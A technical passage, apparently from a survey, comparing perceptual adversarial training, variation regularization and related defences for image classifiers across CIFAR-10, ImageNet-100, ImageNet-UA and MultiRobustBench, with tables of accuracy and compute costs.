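The random strategy's results are also strange. Its models trained on StAdv as one of their attacks, yet their accuracy under it is 1.2% and 1.4%, lower than the 4.8% and 4.6% from L∞ training, which never uses StAdv. Models trained only on StAdv do learn to resist it, so the random models may have trained badly.

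Manifold regularization, Jin and Rinard's method that compares random pairs of images, is more competitive with PAT than its published average makes it look. Its mean accuracy against unseen attacks is 36.2%, but that mean includes LPA, which PAT's leaves out. Over the four attacks in PAT's mean, it averages 42.9%, less than three points below PAT-self. Its union accuracy is also within a point of PAT-self's, although its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

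PAT-AlexNet has about the same clean accuracy as manifold regularization but a higher union accuracy, 27.8% against 21.2%. This advantage comes almost entirely from warping (StAdv), where PAT-AlexNet leads by 36 points. It leads by only four points on recolouring and trails by eight to ten points under L∞ and L2 attacks. Manifold regularization still has almost six times the StAdv accuracy of ordinary L∞ training, even though it uses neither attacks nor a perceptual distance. Some robustness to warping evidently comes from making the network's outputs generally more stable, which is also the aim of VR.

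### Variation regularization with L∞ and L2 sources

Dai and colleagues tested AT-VR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). They used an L∞ source with a bound of 8/255 or an L2 source with a bound of 0.5. They mostly trained ResNet-18s, but also trained a WideResNet and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

Their theory concerns target threat models that contain the source, so they tested each model against both the source and one other attack. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both. The other attack was L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 1, StAdv or ReColorAdv. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy without VR, then with VR.

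| Data, network and source | λ | Clean | Source only | Source + L∞ 12/255 | Source + L2 1 | Source + StAdv | Source + ReColorAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.5 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 28.1 → 33.7 | 24.9 → 24.4 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, L∞ | 0.7 | 85.9 → 72.7 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 28.7 → 35.1 | 20.9 → 22.3 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
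| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, L∞ | 0.1 | 79.7 → 77.8 | 44.4 → 45.4 | 26.1 → 28.4 | 30.8 → 32.1 | 7.3 → 10.6 | 44.4 → 45.4 | 4.4 → 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 6.4 → 13.4 | 34.7 → 40.7 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 66.5 → 67.3 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.2 | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 12.6 → 16.5 | 14.4 → 15.8 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, L2 | 0.75 | 60.9 → 51.5 | 36.0 → 38.3 | 4.0 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 25.7 | 1.8 → 5.1 | 34.9 → 37.0 | 0.4 → 3.1 |
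| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.1 | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 32.4 → 35.6 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 88.9 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 83.1 | 0.0 → 9.5 | 79.1 → 80.4 | 1.3 → 18.0 | 72.2 → 75.3 | 0.0 → 6.8 |

In every row, VR raises accuracy against all the attacks together but lowers clean accuracy. Accuracy on the source attack stays roughly unchanged or rises slightly, except on ImageNette with the L2 source.

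With the L∞ source on CIFAR-10, adding ReColorAdv does not change accuracy. The ResNet-18 without VR has 47.47% accuracy both on the source alone and on the source plus ReColorAdv. The two columns also match for the other two networks, with and without VR. ReColorAdv at this bound succeeds only on images where the L∞ attack already succeeds, so these experiments do not test robustness to unseen recolouring. The small gains in the ReColorAdv column are gains on L∞.

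Most of the improvement in accuracy against all attacks comes from better robustness to StAdv. For the ResNet-18 with the L∞ source, VR raises accuracy against the source plus StAdv from 4.4% to 18.6%, and accuracy against all the attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. Without the first gain, accuracy against all the attacks could not have exceeded 4.4%.

The largest accuracy gain on StAdv is 33.6 points, from 0.8% to 34.4%, for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the L2 source. In another comparison with the same type of network and source, VR reduced the average loss under StAdv from 12.26 to 2.10. Smaller logits could explain part of the lower loss, but not the rise in accuracy.

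On CIFAR-100, gains against StAdv are much smaller, at one to three points. They are also small for VGG-16, though it was trained with a fifth of the penalty weight λ used for the ResNet-18 with the same source. Because λ varies between rows, the table does not show which kind of network benefits most from VR.

ReColorAdv clearly adds to the source attack only on ImageNette with the L2 source. It lowers accuracy from 85.0% to 72.2% without VR and from 83.1% to 75.3% with VR, so VR improves robustness to recolouring here by only about three points. Recolouring can lower accuracy further because the L2 source is very weak on ImageNette. Dai and colleagues resized the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so each has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. An L2 bound of 0.5 spread over that many values allows an average change of only about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

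Dai and colleagues used three random seeds only for the ResNet-18 with the L∞ source on CIFAR-10, because adversarial training took too much compute to repeat for every setting. Small differences in the other settings may be due to chance, but the gains of more than 20 points on StAdv are probably real.

### Adding variation regularization to PAT

Dai and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with PAT-VR, using AlexNet to measure LPIPS. Here they scored each attack separately, as in the original PAT experiments. Values in the table are percentages, and λ = 0 means PAT without VR.

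| LPIPS bound | λ | Union | Clean | StAdv | ReColorAdv | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 86.6 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 44.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 86.9 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 40.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 24.9 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 27.8 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 72.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 29.4 | 35.1 |

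At a bound of 0.5, VR with λ = 0.1 has about the same effect as switching from L∞ training to PAT. Accuracy rises by 39 points under StAdv and 20 under ReColorAdv, but falls by about seven under L∞ and L2. Union accuracy rises by more than 20 points, while clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

Adding VR gives a better trade-off between union and clean accuracy than enlarging PAT's bound. AlexNet-bounded PAT at 0.7 has a union accuracy of 16.7% and a clean accuracy of 80.0%, both lower than PAT-VR at 0.5. VR therefore seems to do more than strengthen PAT's training attack. PAT-VR's 80.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv is also close to the 81.2% from training on ReColorAdv at double the usual bound, although PAT-VR never trains on that attack.

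Almost all of this improvement appears between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, where accuracy under StAdv rises from 9.4% to 44.9%. This may be a threshold effect, but with only one model at each setting, the jump could also be due to chance. Distinguishing the two would require more values of λ and repeated runs.

At a bound of 1.0, VR with λ = 0.1 raises union accuracy by only one point, from 27.8% to 28.8%. The baseline figure comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, so a difference this small could reflect chance or small differences between the two groups' training runs. Union accuracy also cannot exceed accuracy under L∞ attacks, which is 29.4%, so it has little room to improve unless VR makes the model more robust to those attacks. Accuracy under StAdv falls by nearly three points, while accuracy under ReColorAdv rises by about three.

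### Fine-tuning on geometric masks

PAT and VR improve robustness to warping more than to recolouring in most of these experiments. Shape and colour also differ under another kind of attack, in which Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons over photographs (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*). These masks are easy to see, and the attack does not search for the most damaging one.

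They fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for three passes through the training data. Half the training images had masks with an opacity of 64 out of 255. The first copy trained on one grid of triangles in one colour scheme, the second on the same grid in two colour schemes, and the third on randomly chosen grids in the same two colour schemes.

All three fine-tuned copies became robust to masks with new shapes. The researchers measured how often a mask made a network misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. Masks made of pentagons or 20-sided polygons in a familiar colour scheme fooled every copy on less than 16% of these images, compared with 38.7% (pentagons) and 46.8% (20-sided polygons) for the original network. The copies also handled different numbers of polygons and a grid rotated by 45 degrees, although the rotated grid was a weak test because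 it had little effect on the original network either.

In another test, the researchers covered ImageNette photographs with hexagons at an opacity of 128. The first copy classified 87.2% of them correctly, even though it had trained only with triangles at half that opacity. The original network classified 26.2% correctly, and six people averaged 93.3%.

New colours were harder. The first copy did worse on both colour schemes it had not trained on, and all three copies did worse on a scheme that none of them had seen. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that networks learn to ignore changes in shape and colour separately. The masks vary the shape and colour of an overlay, while StAdv warps the photograph itself and ReColorAdv recolours it, so this conclusion doesn't contradict the finding that L∞ training helps more against ReColorAdv than against StAdv.

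More varied training did help with new colours. The copies that trained on two colour schemes lost less accuracy on the unseen scheme than the copy that trained on one. The copy that also trained on random grids did best on masks that were new in both shape and colour, by a margin of 18%. (The paper calls this copy "v4" at that point, but lists only three copies, and the description matches the third.)

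## Results on texture attacks and on benchmarks of many unseen attacks

On the JPEG attack, which changes texture more than colour or shape, PAT has no advantage over L2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues included this attack in their ImageNet-100 tests at a bound of 0.125:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under JPEG attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 10.8% |
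| L2 | 75.3% | 56.6% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 74.8% |
| All attacks, random choice | 78.6% | 61.3% |
| PAT-self | 72.6% | 53.0% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 55.9% |

PAT and L2 training do equally well on JPEG attacks, which neither uses in training. Both score more than 40 points higher than L∞ training. PAT closes none of the 18-point gap between L2 training and training on JPEG itself, whereas PAT-self closed about two thirds of the corresponding gap on warping.

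L2 training probably transfers so well because JPEG's frequency transform, apart from some rescaling, rotates the list of 64 values in each eight-by-eight patch, and a rotation does not change L2 length. If all 64 coefficients change by 1, the change has an L2 length of 8 in both the coefficients and the pixels. However, the waves that the coefficients represent can add up at a single pixel and change it by about 7. This is far larger than any single-pixel change used in L∞ training, although the total L2 size is similar to that of the changes used in L2 training.

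### The attacks in ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to test classifiers on many attacks that played no part in their training. The latest edition has nineteen attacks, and eight of them determine a model's score. Each attack is a function A that takes an image x and a list of settings δ and produces an altered image. For the snow attack, the settings are the brightness of individual snowflakes. PGD searches for the settings that raise the loss most:

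$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),y\big),\qquad p=2\text{ or }\infty$$

(The published formula minimizes the loss, which must be a mistake.) The bound applies to the settings, not the image, so PGD can use its simple L2 and L∞ projections, which do not work for an LPIPS bound. The eight main attacks take 80 to 100 steps on ImageNet.

The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The L∞ model was trained with a bound of 8/255 and the L2 model with a bound of 5.

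| Attack | What the search adjusts | No defence | L∞ training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Frequency coefficients | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | A smooth warp, adapted from StAdv | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Rings like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Colour shifts within horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Colours and edges of overlaid polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
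| Pixel | How coarse each block of the image looks | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Brightness of each snowflake | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Stripes across the image | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| **Average** | | **1.6%** | **10.0%** | **13.9%** |

The average in the last row is the benchmark's summary score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy). Each attack has a low, a medium and a high bound, and UA2 normally uses the medium one. To check that the medium bounds leave the object recognizable, Kang and colleagues asked people to choose each image's label from several options. The majority vote of four raters per image was correct for 95.4% of the unaltered images and about 91% of the attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest on the Glitch attack, at 80.2%.

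ImageNet-UA uses a looser standard than PAT for which changes to an image count as attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues designed PAT to defend against changes that people would not notice, but snow and layers of coloured polygons are easy to see. Most of ImageNet-UA therefore lies outside the perceptual threat model, and a low score on it does not mean that PAT fails at its stated aim.

### How the summary score is computed

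The first edition of ImageNet-UA used a different score. There, Kang and colleagues compared each model with the best that adversarial training could do against the same attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A at bound ε<sub>k</sub>, and ATA is the best accuracy at that bound among models trained on A. The six bounds were chosen so that each attack was about as hard for adversarial training as the L∞ attack. The summary score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks.

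UA2 has no such correction. An attack that defeats every model, as Kaleidoscope does with these ResNet-50s, hardly affects their ranking, but an attack on which models differ widely can decide it. Here, JPEG decides the ranking of the L2 and L∞ models. It contributes 4.1 points to their difference in UA2, which is only 3.9 points in total. Without JPEG, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L∞ model 10.4%.

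Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training. For these two ResNet-50s, that advice depends on the result of a single attack. L2 training also scored higher in the first edition, with a best mUAR of 50.7 against 42.3 for L∞ training, but the attacks there included JPEG and L1, both of which may favour L2-trained models.

### PAT and VR on ImageNet-UA

To save compute, Kang and colleagues tested PAT and PAT-VR only on ImageNet-100, again with ResNet-50s:

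| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞, bound 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, bound 18.8 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT-VR | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT scores 1.2 points higher than L2 training and has higher clean accuracy. The paper's main text gives 22.6% for the best L-p model, which would make the gain 3.6 points, but no L-p model in the detailed results has that score.

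Both gains are small compared with PAT's lead on StAdv in the original ImageNet-100 tests, which was 16 points for PAT-AlexNet and 29 for PAT-self. They may also come only from better resistance to warping. UA2 is an average over eight attacks, and one of them, the elastic attack, is closely related to StAdv. A gain of about ten points on that attack alone would raise UA2 by 1.2 points. The score is therefore not evidence that PAT resists texture or weather attacks better than L2 training does.

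The evidence for PAT-VR is stronger. It leads L2 training by an average of 4.5 points, or 36 points summed over the attacks. The elastic attack could account for all of that only if PAT-VR did exceptionally well on it, so VR probably helps against some of the other attacks too. However, adding VR to PAT lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

It is hard to judge how much of this is chance. Kang and colleagues repeated the attacks on two full-ImageNet models with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of UA2 was 0.1 points or less. But they do not report repeated training runs, and results usually vary more across training runs than across repeated attacks. VR also helped in Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' test on 11 unseen attacks, but that test is not independent support because Dai is first author on the paper that introduced VR.

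### Larger networks and more data

Several newer networks do much better on full ImageNet than the ResNet-50s, and none of them uses a perceptual distance in training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 23.1% |
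| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training | 76.1% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 19.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 29.9% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. A ViT (vision transformer) processes an image as a sequence of patches, and DINOv2 is a ViT trained on a large collection of unlabelled images.

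These scores cannot be compared directly with PAT-VR's 29.5%, because telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling 100 apart. The L2-trained ResNet-50s scored 25.0% on ImageNet-100 and 13.9% on full ImageNet, which gives a rough idea of the difference, though their training bounds also differed. A PAT-trained ResNet-50 would probably score well below DINOv2 or the L∞-trained ViT on full ImageNet. That gap would reflect the networks' size and pretraining, so it would not show whether PAT or VR could improve a large network further, which Kang and colleagues did not test.

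DINOv2's score may also be too high. Its accuracy was 15.3% under ordinary PGD with an L∞ bound of 4/255, but 0.0% under the two stronger PGD variants from AutoAttack. An L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% in the same comparison. Since ImageNet-UA also uses ordinary PGD, a stronger optimizer might lower DINOv2's scores on the other attacks.

On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, two additions to L-p training raised UA2 considerably. PixMix, which blends training images with pictures such as fractals, raised the UA2 of an L∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4%. Training on a set of generated images 1,000 times the size of CIFAR-10 gave a UA2 of 51.5% with L∞ training and 51.2% with L2 training.

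Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add to images so that a model resists several L-p attacks at once, reached 51.1%. Kang and colleagues describe this as a rise from 21.4% for the best L-p baseline, but their own results include an L2-trained model that reached 45.8%, which makes the gain about 5 points instead of 30. The 21.4% baseline has a clean accuracy of 95.5%, almost the same as an undefended network's, so its adversarial training may not have worked properly.

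### MultiRobustBench and the competitiveness ratio

The three developers of VR and three other researchers built a second benchmark, MultiRobustBench, for CIFAR-10 models. It has nine types of attack: L1, L2, L∞, elastic, two versions of JPEG, ReColorAdv, StAdv and LPIPS-bounded attacks. Each type is run at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in all. The first release covered 16 defended models.

Accuracy under a weak attack is not comparable with accuracy under a strong one. *MultiRobustBench* therefore divides each model's accuracy by the best accuracy that any model could reach against the same attack, which the researchers estimate by adversarial training. The result is the competitiveness ratio (CR). For a set of attacks K, the two summary scores are the average and the minimum:

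$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc\*(P) is the best achievable accuracy under that attack. If a model has 30% accuracy and the best achievable accuracy is 60%, its ratio is 50.

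The table below illustrates the ratio using the original CIFAR-10 results for PAT and VR. It covers the four attacks in those results at one strength each, and the reference for each attack is the best model trained on that attack. The values are not leaderboard scores. The PAT-VR model has an LPIPS bound of 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

| Training | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
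| L∞ | 93 | 40 | 6 | 67 | 52 | 6 |
| L2 | 75 | 100 | 10 | 66 | 63 | 10 |
| PAT-self | 58 | 73 | 61 | 87 | 70 | 58 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 55 | 70 | 85 | 83 | 73 | 55 |
| PAT-VR | 60 | 78 | 59 | 99 | 74 | 59 |

L2 training is seven points behind PAT-self on the average but 48 points behind on the worst ratio, because it has almost no robustness to warping. PAT and PAT-VR do best on both measures here, but the worst case becomes much harsher with 20 strengths per attack. *MultiRobustBench* reports that existing defences have made progress on average, but that every model tested does worse than random guessing (10% accuracy on CIFAR-10) against its worst attack.

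LPIPS-bounded attacks could be enough to cause this for many of the models. The strongest in the benchmark have a bound of 0.5. When Laidlaw and colleagues ran LPA at that bound on CIFAR-10, using AlexNet to measure LPIPS distance, no model had an accuracy above the 9.8% of PAT-AlexNet. PAT-VR may be an exception, since Dai and colleagues report that it improves on PAT by 21% under LPIPS-based attacks. If so, its worst attack would be of another type.

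The worst-case score also depends heavily on the maximum strength researchers choose for each attack. Any model fails if the attack is strong enough. Dividing by the best achievable accuracy corrects for this only in part, because a model trained on one very strong attack can keep some accuracy at strengths where a general defence has none.

The leaderboard lists the share of attacks that each model was trained on, which matters when comparing averages. PAT trains on one of the nine attack types, LPIPS-bounded attacks, and L∞ training uses another, L∞ attacks.

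MultiRobustBench also reports a stability constant, which measures how much a model's robustness changes between strengths of the same attack. For example, a model trained on L2 changes of up to 0.50 should not become much less robust at 0.51. VR has much the same aim. The benchmark's developers advise comparing stability constants only between models with the same training threat model.

### Random corruptions

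Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PAT on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two sets of randomly distorted test images. On CIFAR-10-C, the two versions of PAT had relative errors of 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.54 for L2 training. Relative error is the increase in a model's error from clean to distorted images, divided by the same increase for a reference model, so lower is better.

A model can have a lower relative error and still make more mistakes in total. PAT-AlexNet misclassifies 28.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15.0% for the L2-trained model, so PAT-AlexNet's error can rise less and still end up higher.

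Random corruptions are also a weaker test than optimized attacks, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Kang and colleagues ran their eight attacks on full ImageNet with random settings and compared the results with those of the optimized versions. The table also gives the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, which counts all mistakes; lower is better. AugMix and DeepAugment vary the training images without using attacks.

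| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimized settings | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% | 61.1 |
| L∞ attacks | 40.6% | 10.0% | 85.1 |
| L2 attacks | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |

The adversarially trained models are the worst on random settings and on ImageNet-C, but the best on optimized settings. A developer who tested only with random corruptions would choose DeepAugment and get a model that almost any optimized attack defeats.

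Random search can miss harmful settings because they can be very rare. If one in 10,000 permitted snowfalls fools a model, 1,000 random tries miss all of them about 90% of the time, while a gradient search can move towards one step by step. In a comparison by Kang and colleagues, accuracy averaged 74.1% after a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% after a gradient search. Snow with random settings lowers an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy by less than half a point, but optimized snow lowers it to 0.1%. The optimized snow is not heavier, and in the first edition's examples the flakes became fainter during the search.

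By contrast, Kaleidoscope's polygons reduce the undefended ResNet-50 to 6.3% accuracy even with random settings. Most of the damage therefore comes from covering the image with unfamiliar shapes, as with Zimmerli and colleagues' geometric masks.

Optimization helps even an attacker who has no access to the target model. Kang and colleagues optimized images against an undefended ViT and tested them on an undefended ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's average accuracy over the eight attacks was 43.2%, compared with 56.4% when the attack settings were random.

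## What the methods cost in compute and clean accuracy

PAT and VR both slow training, and their models usually misclassify more unaltered images than models trained on L∞ or L2 attacks. Neither method slows the trained classifier, which is an ordinary network that runs without the attack or the LPIPS network.

### Network passes per image

Most of the time in adversarial training goes to searching for adversarial examples. Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) requires one forward pass, which runs an image through the network, and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

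Fast-LPA needs an extra forward pass per step, because it makes a trial move and measures the change in LPIPS before it sets the length of the real one. In self-bounded PAT, the pass that computes the loss also supplies the activations for LPIPS. With AlexNet as the distance network, the classifier and AlexNet need separate passes. For T steps, Laidlaw and colleagues count 2T + 1 forward and T + 1 backward passes for the self-bounded attack, and 3T + 1 and 2T + 1 for the externally bounded one. With ten steps, their formulas give:

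| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10 |
| Fast-LPA, self-bounded | 21 | 11 |
| Fast-LPA, AlexNet-bounded | 31 | 21 |
| LPA, AlexNet-bounded | 155 | 105 |
| PPGD, AlexNet-bounded | 130 | 130 |

The last two rows assume that each projection takes three rounds of Newton's method. Either attack would need 13 times as many passes as PGD. (The backward counts for Fast-LPA seem to be one too high. The algorithm computes one gradient per step in each network, and the paper's text says that the self-bounded attack needs no more backward passes than PGD.)

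The attack in self-bounded PAT takes 60% longer than PGD if forward and backward passes take equally long, and 43% longer if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. Laidlaw and colleagues' description of PAT as nearly as fast as adversarial training is therefore generous for this version.

PAT saves some time by attacking only the images that the classifier already gets right. If it gets 80% of the batch right, the average falls from 32 passes per image to about 27, including the extra forward pass that checks the prediction. PGD training takes 20 passes without this shortcut but could use it too, so the saving is not specific to the perceptual attack.

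The AlexNet-bounded attack uses more passes in total than the self-bounded attack but may well be faster. Only ten of its forward and ten of its backward passes go through the ResNet-50, the same as for PGD. The rest go through AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, compared with roughly fifty in the ResNet-50.

### Reported training times

Self-bounded PAT took about 12 hours for CIFAR-10 on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and about five days for ImageNet-100 on four. Laidlaw and colleagues give no time for L∞ or L2 training on the same hardware, so their claim about speed is based on the pass counts.

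The PAT paper compares PAT with training on all four CIFAR-10 test attacks, which takes four times as long when every step uses the average or the largest of the four losses. That would take about two days on the same GPU. On ImageNet-100, where the paper tests five narrow attacks, training on all of them could have taken more than three weeks on four GPUs.

Measurements in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) suggest a larger gap in training time between PAT and L-p training. PAT took 28 hours on CIFAR-10 and 94 hours on ImageNet-12, which has only 12 classes, while training a ResNet-50 with TRADES on ImageNet-100 took 39 hours. The comparison is loose because the number of epochs, the attack settings and the hardware may have differed.

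L∞ training can also be much faster than it is with ten-step PGD. Fast adversarial training uses a single gradient step from a random starting point. Dolatabadi and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 31 minutes, compared with 293 minutes for PGD training, and the model was no less robust to L∞ attacks. The single-step method is specific to L∞ bounds, and PAT has no equivalent. Robustness also sometimes collapses to zero during single-step training.

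### The second search in VR

With an L-p source and ten steps, VR's search for the pair of images takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, because each step updates both images. The ordinary attack adds ten of each, so AT-VR needs three times as many passes as adversarial training.

By the same count, PAT-VR takes even more compute, with about 90 forward and 60 backward passes when AlexNet is the distance network. About 30 of each go through the classifier, again three times as many as in PGD training.

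Dai and colleagues estimate that AT-VR can take three times as much compute as adversarial training, but they publish no training times. They tested whether fewer steps would be enough, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 source. The pass counts below include the final passes that update the weights, and union accuracy covers L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

| Training | Steps | Forward and backward passes, each | Clean | Union |
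|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 2 | 89.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 10 | 11 | 88.5% | 0.3% |
| AT-VR, λ = 1 | 1 | 6 | 86.9% | 10.1% |
| AT-VR, λ = 1 | 10 | 33 | 85.2% | 11.8% |

One-step AT-VR keeps most of the gain in union accuracy with about half as many passes as ordinary ten-step training, and it has higher clean accuracy than ten-step AT-VR. With an L2 source, most of the extra compute for VR can therefore be avoided. Dai and colleagues found that a single step does not work well with an L∞ source, because one-step adversarial training performs poorly there. They did not report a one-step version of PAT-VR.

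### Training on part of the data

Dolatabadi and colleagues reduce the cost of adversarial training by attacking fewer images instead of making each attack cheaper. They train on a coreset, a weighted subset of the training images chosen to have nearly the same loss gradient as the full set. If V is the full set and g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the attacked version of image i with respect to the classifier's weights, the method looks for a subset S and weights γ<sub>j</sub> that minimize

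$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,g_j\Big\rVert$$

An exact solution is out of reach for a large dataset, so the method approximates one:

1. Train on all the images for the first part of the schedule.
2. Attack every training image and compute the gradients for the classifier's last layer only, which is much cheaper than computing them for the whole network.
3. Use a greedy algorithm, either CRAIG or GradMatch, to choose whole batches of images and their weights.
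4. Run adversarial training on the chosen batches, and repeat the selection every few passes through the data.

The method works with any kind of attack, including Fast-LPA. Dolatabadi and colleagues kept 40% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 50% on ImageNet-12. The table gives their results with CRAIG; those with GradMatch are similar.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Mean over five unseen attacks | Mean over PPGD and LPA | Minutes |
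|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full PAT | 86.0% | 48.0% | 15.3% | 1,683 |
| CIFAR-10, coreset | 83.2% | 46.6% | 13.5% | 767 |
| ImageNet-12, full PAT | 91.2% | 53.2% | 23.3% | 5,613 |
| ImageNet-12, coreset | 87.0% | 53.1% | 22.6% | 2,817 |

Training is 2.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and almost exactly twice as fast on ImageNet-12. The CIFAR-10 speed-up is smaller than the 2.5 times that a 40% subset might suggest, because the method starts with the full dataset and attacks every image again each time it selects a subset. Clean accuracy falls by three to four points, while mean accuracy on unseen attacks hardly changes. Union accuracy could have fallen more than the mean, as it did when Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to Fast-LPA.

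Simply training for less time may work as well. In an L∞ experiment with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues halved the number of passes through the full dataset:

| L∞ training | Clean | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, full schedule | 86.3% | 45.5% | 2,713 |
| Coreset, full schedule | 83.6% | 41.8% | 1,365 |
| Full data, half schedule | 86.8% | 48.9% | 1,024 |
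| Coreset, half schedule | 83.2% | 48.9% | 517 |

Training on all the data for half the schedule was faster than training on the coreset for the full schedule, and it gave better accuracy of both kinds. Combining the coreset with the half schedule saved the most time, but clean accuracy was again more than three points lower. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not report this test for PAT, so it is unclear how much of PAT's 100-pass schedule is necessary.

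### Clean accuracy beside union accuracy

The next table lists clean and union accuracy for the ResNet-50s in Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT experiments and for Dai and colleagues' PAT-VR models. The union covers the L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks, plus the JPEG attack on ImageNet-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 union | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
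| No attacks | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% |
| PAT-VR, bound 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | – | – |
| PAT-VR, bound 1.0, λ = 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | – | – |

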